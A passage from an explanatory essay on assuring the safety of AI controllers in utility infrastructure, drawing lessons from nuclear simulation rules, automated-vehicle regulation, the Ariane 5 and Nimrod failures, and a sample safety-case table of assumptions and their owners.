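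*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, goes further by distinguishing AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can only influence one indirectly, and AI isolated well enough that it can't affect one. It also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, partly with additional methods, or not at all. A setpoint optimiser above independent relays might belong in the isolated group, but the town's battery controller would not, because it determines how much emergency energy remains. The report gives only guidance. ISO and IEC designed a follow-up series, TS 22440, to supply requirements.

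In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise utility operators to understand the risks of AI before adopting it, demand that vendors be open about AI in their products, test the AI, and keep humans and fail-safes in place. They also warn against leaving safety decisions to large language models. The advice is sensible but voluntary. Pendleton and colleagues write that few guardrails have emerged for AI's most acute risks, and urge the United States to act before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that reversing course becomes too expensive.

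### How nuclear and automated-driving regulators judge simulators

Nuclear regulators have relied on simulation for half a century because nobody can test a full-size power reactor by draining its coolant. US rules limit the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 1,204°C after a pipe break. A company can calculate that temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more residual heat than an older standard predicted, or with a realistic model and a stated margin of uncertainty.

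The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how to justify such a model in its Regulatory Guide 1.203. The developer starts by ranking the physical processes that matter in a given accident, then compares the code with experiments on those processes and explains why results from small test rigs carry over to a full-size reactor. In the decades before the guide, the US government had built a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho, about a fiftieth the size of a commercial one, to collect data from deliberate losses of coolant.

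With a realistic model, engineers often run 59 simulations with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. Since $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$, the hottest result exceeds at least 95% of possible outcomes with 95% confidence. Scenario sampling for learned controllers uses the same logic and has the same weakness, because both methods cover only the uncertainties that engineers include. The methods differ in the experiments used to set the input ranges.

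Responsibility is also clearer. The plant's operator submits its application under oath or affirmation, and NRC staff write their own evaluation, sometimes with calculations from the agency's own codes. Suppliers must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. If errors or changes in the model shift the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F (28°C), the operator must report the shift within 30 days and propose a schedule for new analysis or other action. The operator reports smaller changes annually. A similar rule for the town might require a report when the estimated start time changes by more than a minute.

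Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer of automated vehicles that wants credit for virtual tests must document the credibility of all its simulation tools. It must show what the tools can do, how closely their results match physical tests, that the data and code are sound, that the people using the tools are competent, and that the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The authority that approves the vehicle, or a technical service working for it, reviews this evidence and can check it against physical tests. The credit applies only to the conditions that the manufacturer validated, so a simulator validated only for dry motorways earns no credit for snow.

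Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more directly by requiring each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives itself. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable. If utilities had an equivalent, the authorised company could still pursue the generator maker for its costs, but the public would know from the start whom to hold to account.

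The nuclear approach would be too expensive for a town battery, and a grid has no standard test track. But a small system can still use the most valuable part of both approaches by checking the simulator against the physical system under the conditions that matter. On a cold but quiet night, with crews ready, the town's utility could open the line breaker and time the generator's response. Planners can't deliberately recreate a severe disturbance on a national grid, so they depend on smaller tests and good recordings of real events.

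### Whether outsiders can check a certificate

If the regulator has the battery controller, the model, the specification and the vendor's certificate, it can run a small checker to confirm the proof without trusting the vendor. It still has to establish that the proof applies to the equipment in the town. Andrew Dickson, the critic of guaranteed safe AI, writes that there is "no straightforward way" to know that the machine in front of us is the one the proof describes, free of secret backdoors and manufacturing defects.

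*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication backed by tamper-resistant hardware. The fingerprint described earlier can tie the proof to a particular file. A trusted chip can also measure the software it loads and sign the result with a secret key. The regulator then compares the signed result with the fingerprint in the proof. A match is good evidence of what is running, provided that the regulator trusts the chip's maker and nobody has extracted the key. This partly answers Dickson's objection for computers, but it doesn't answer it for the physical plant, because no chip can confirm that a technician connected the level sensor to the right tank.

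The check is harder when a vendor wants to keep its network secret or a utility doesn't want to publish a map of its grid. A zero-knowledge proof could help, since it lets an outsider verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. The vendor could show that it has a network with a given fingerprint and a certificate that passes the checker, without disclosing the network. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the checker directly, which could be a serious obstacle for certificates with millions of cases.

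Ammann says a verified product's safety claims must stay intact as it passes between organisations if, for example, a regulator is to accept a vendor's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ammann says existing cryptographic tools still have to be adapted for this. Even with better cryptography, if the vendor hides the model along with the network, the regulator can confirm that the proof is valid but can't see that it assumes a 10-minute start. The regulator and the utility, at least, need to be able to read the assumptions.

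### Whether written assumptions shift the blame

A sceptic could say that a proof gives the developer a convenient excuse. Whenever something goes wrong, the developer can point to a violated assumption and say the theorem still holds. The more assumptions the developer lists, the easier this defence becomes. A contract might require the utility to ensure that "all parameters are accurate", which sounds reasonable but makes the utility responsible for every modelling error.

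If a safety proof relies on 200 simulator parameters and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. A developer who knows this can't honestly treat a wrong parameter as an unforeseeable accident.

Supporters can answer, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* does, that a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in June 1996, shows the harm a poorly recorded assumption can do. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where a value related to horizontal speed safely fitted into a 16-bit number, which can hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value no longer fitted, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The inquiry found that partners at several contractual levels had agreed to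 leave the value unprotected, but the reason was buried in so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

The Ariane case supports both sides. A clear list of assumptions would have given someone a chance to ask whether the old limit still applied. But the partners had agreed on the assumption, and this protected no one because nobody was responsible for checking it against the new rocket. Written assumptions make fault easier to trace only if each one has an owner who accepted it beforehand and has a practical way to test it. The utility can reasonably take responsibility for the start time if it is allowed to run timed tests, but not for a secret setting in the maker's software, which it can't test.

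The law already limits how far a developer can use assumptions to avoid liability. Under the EU product liability directive, no contract term can reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and two manufacturers liable for the same damage each owe the victim the full amount. A record showing that the maker supplied the figure and that the developer never asked for confirmation would matter a great deal when the two later divide the cost between themselves. Proofs probably make blame easier to assign when utilities negotiate the list of assumptions, but easier to avoid when a vendor adds the list as an appendix just before delivery.

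### What the safety case should record

After the outage, suppose the town's utility commissions a new proof with a larger reserve. The controller must now keep the displayed charge at 1.9 MWh or more. If the display is at most 0.1 MWh too high, the battery really holds at least 1.8, which supplies 6 MW for 18 minutes. The safety case could include these entries:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Monitoring | Withdraw the guarantee if |
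|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator carries the town within 18 minutes | Utility's plant manager | Timed starts in freezing weather | Time every monthly start | A start takes over 16 minutes, or its software changes |
| Demand stays at or below 6 MW | Utility's planners | Ten winters of meter data, plus new connections | Live meter | Demand passes 5.8 MW |
| The charge display is at most 0.1 MWh too high | Battery maker | Yearly full discharge | Compare energy in and out | The two differ by more than 0.05 MWh |
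| The running network is the verified one | Controller developer | Fingerprint in the proof | Check at every restart | The fingerprint differs |

The triggers for start time, demand and the charge display leave a margin, so the utility will usually have time to act before the assumption fails. A changed fingerprint leaves no margin because the wrong network is already installed, so the backup controller should run the battery until someone restores the verified network. The software trigger would have prevented the January outage if the maker had announced its change, and the timed monthly start would have caught the problem even without an announcement. The safety case should also record the source and date of every figure, the versions of the simulator and proof checker, and anything the proof leaves out, such as a battery fire.

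Withdrawing the guarantee has to change how the plant runs. In the town's case, the controller would stop trading, a simple backup controller would fill the battery, and an engineer would investigate. The shift supervisor should be able to order this without asking the department that earns money from trading. The controller should resume only after the owner has supplied a new value and the verifier has repeated the proof with it. The guarantee should lapse automatically if nobody renews the evidence by a set date.

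Complete forms don't help if nobody reads them. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left many hazards open or unclassified in the aircraft's safety case, and that the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the work without reading the contractor's reports. People at each organisation had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. A utility can guard against this by having the owner of each assumption sign for that entry, having one named executive then sign the whole safety case, and paying an independent reviewer to look for reasons to reject it.
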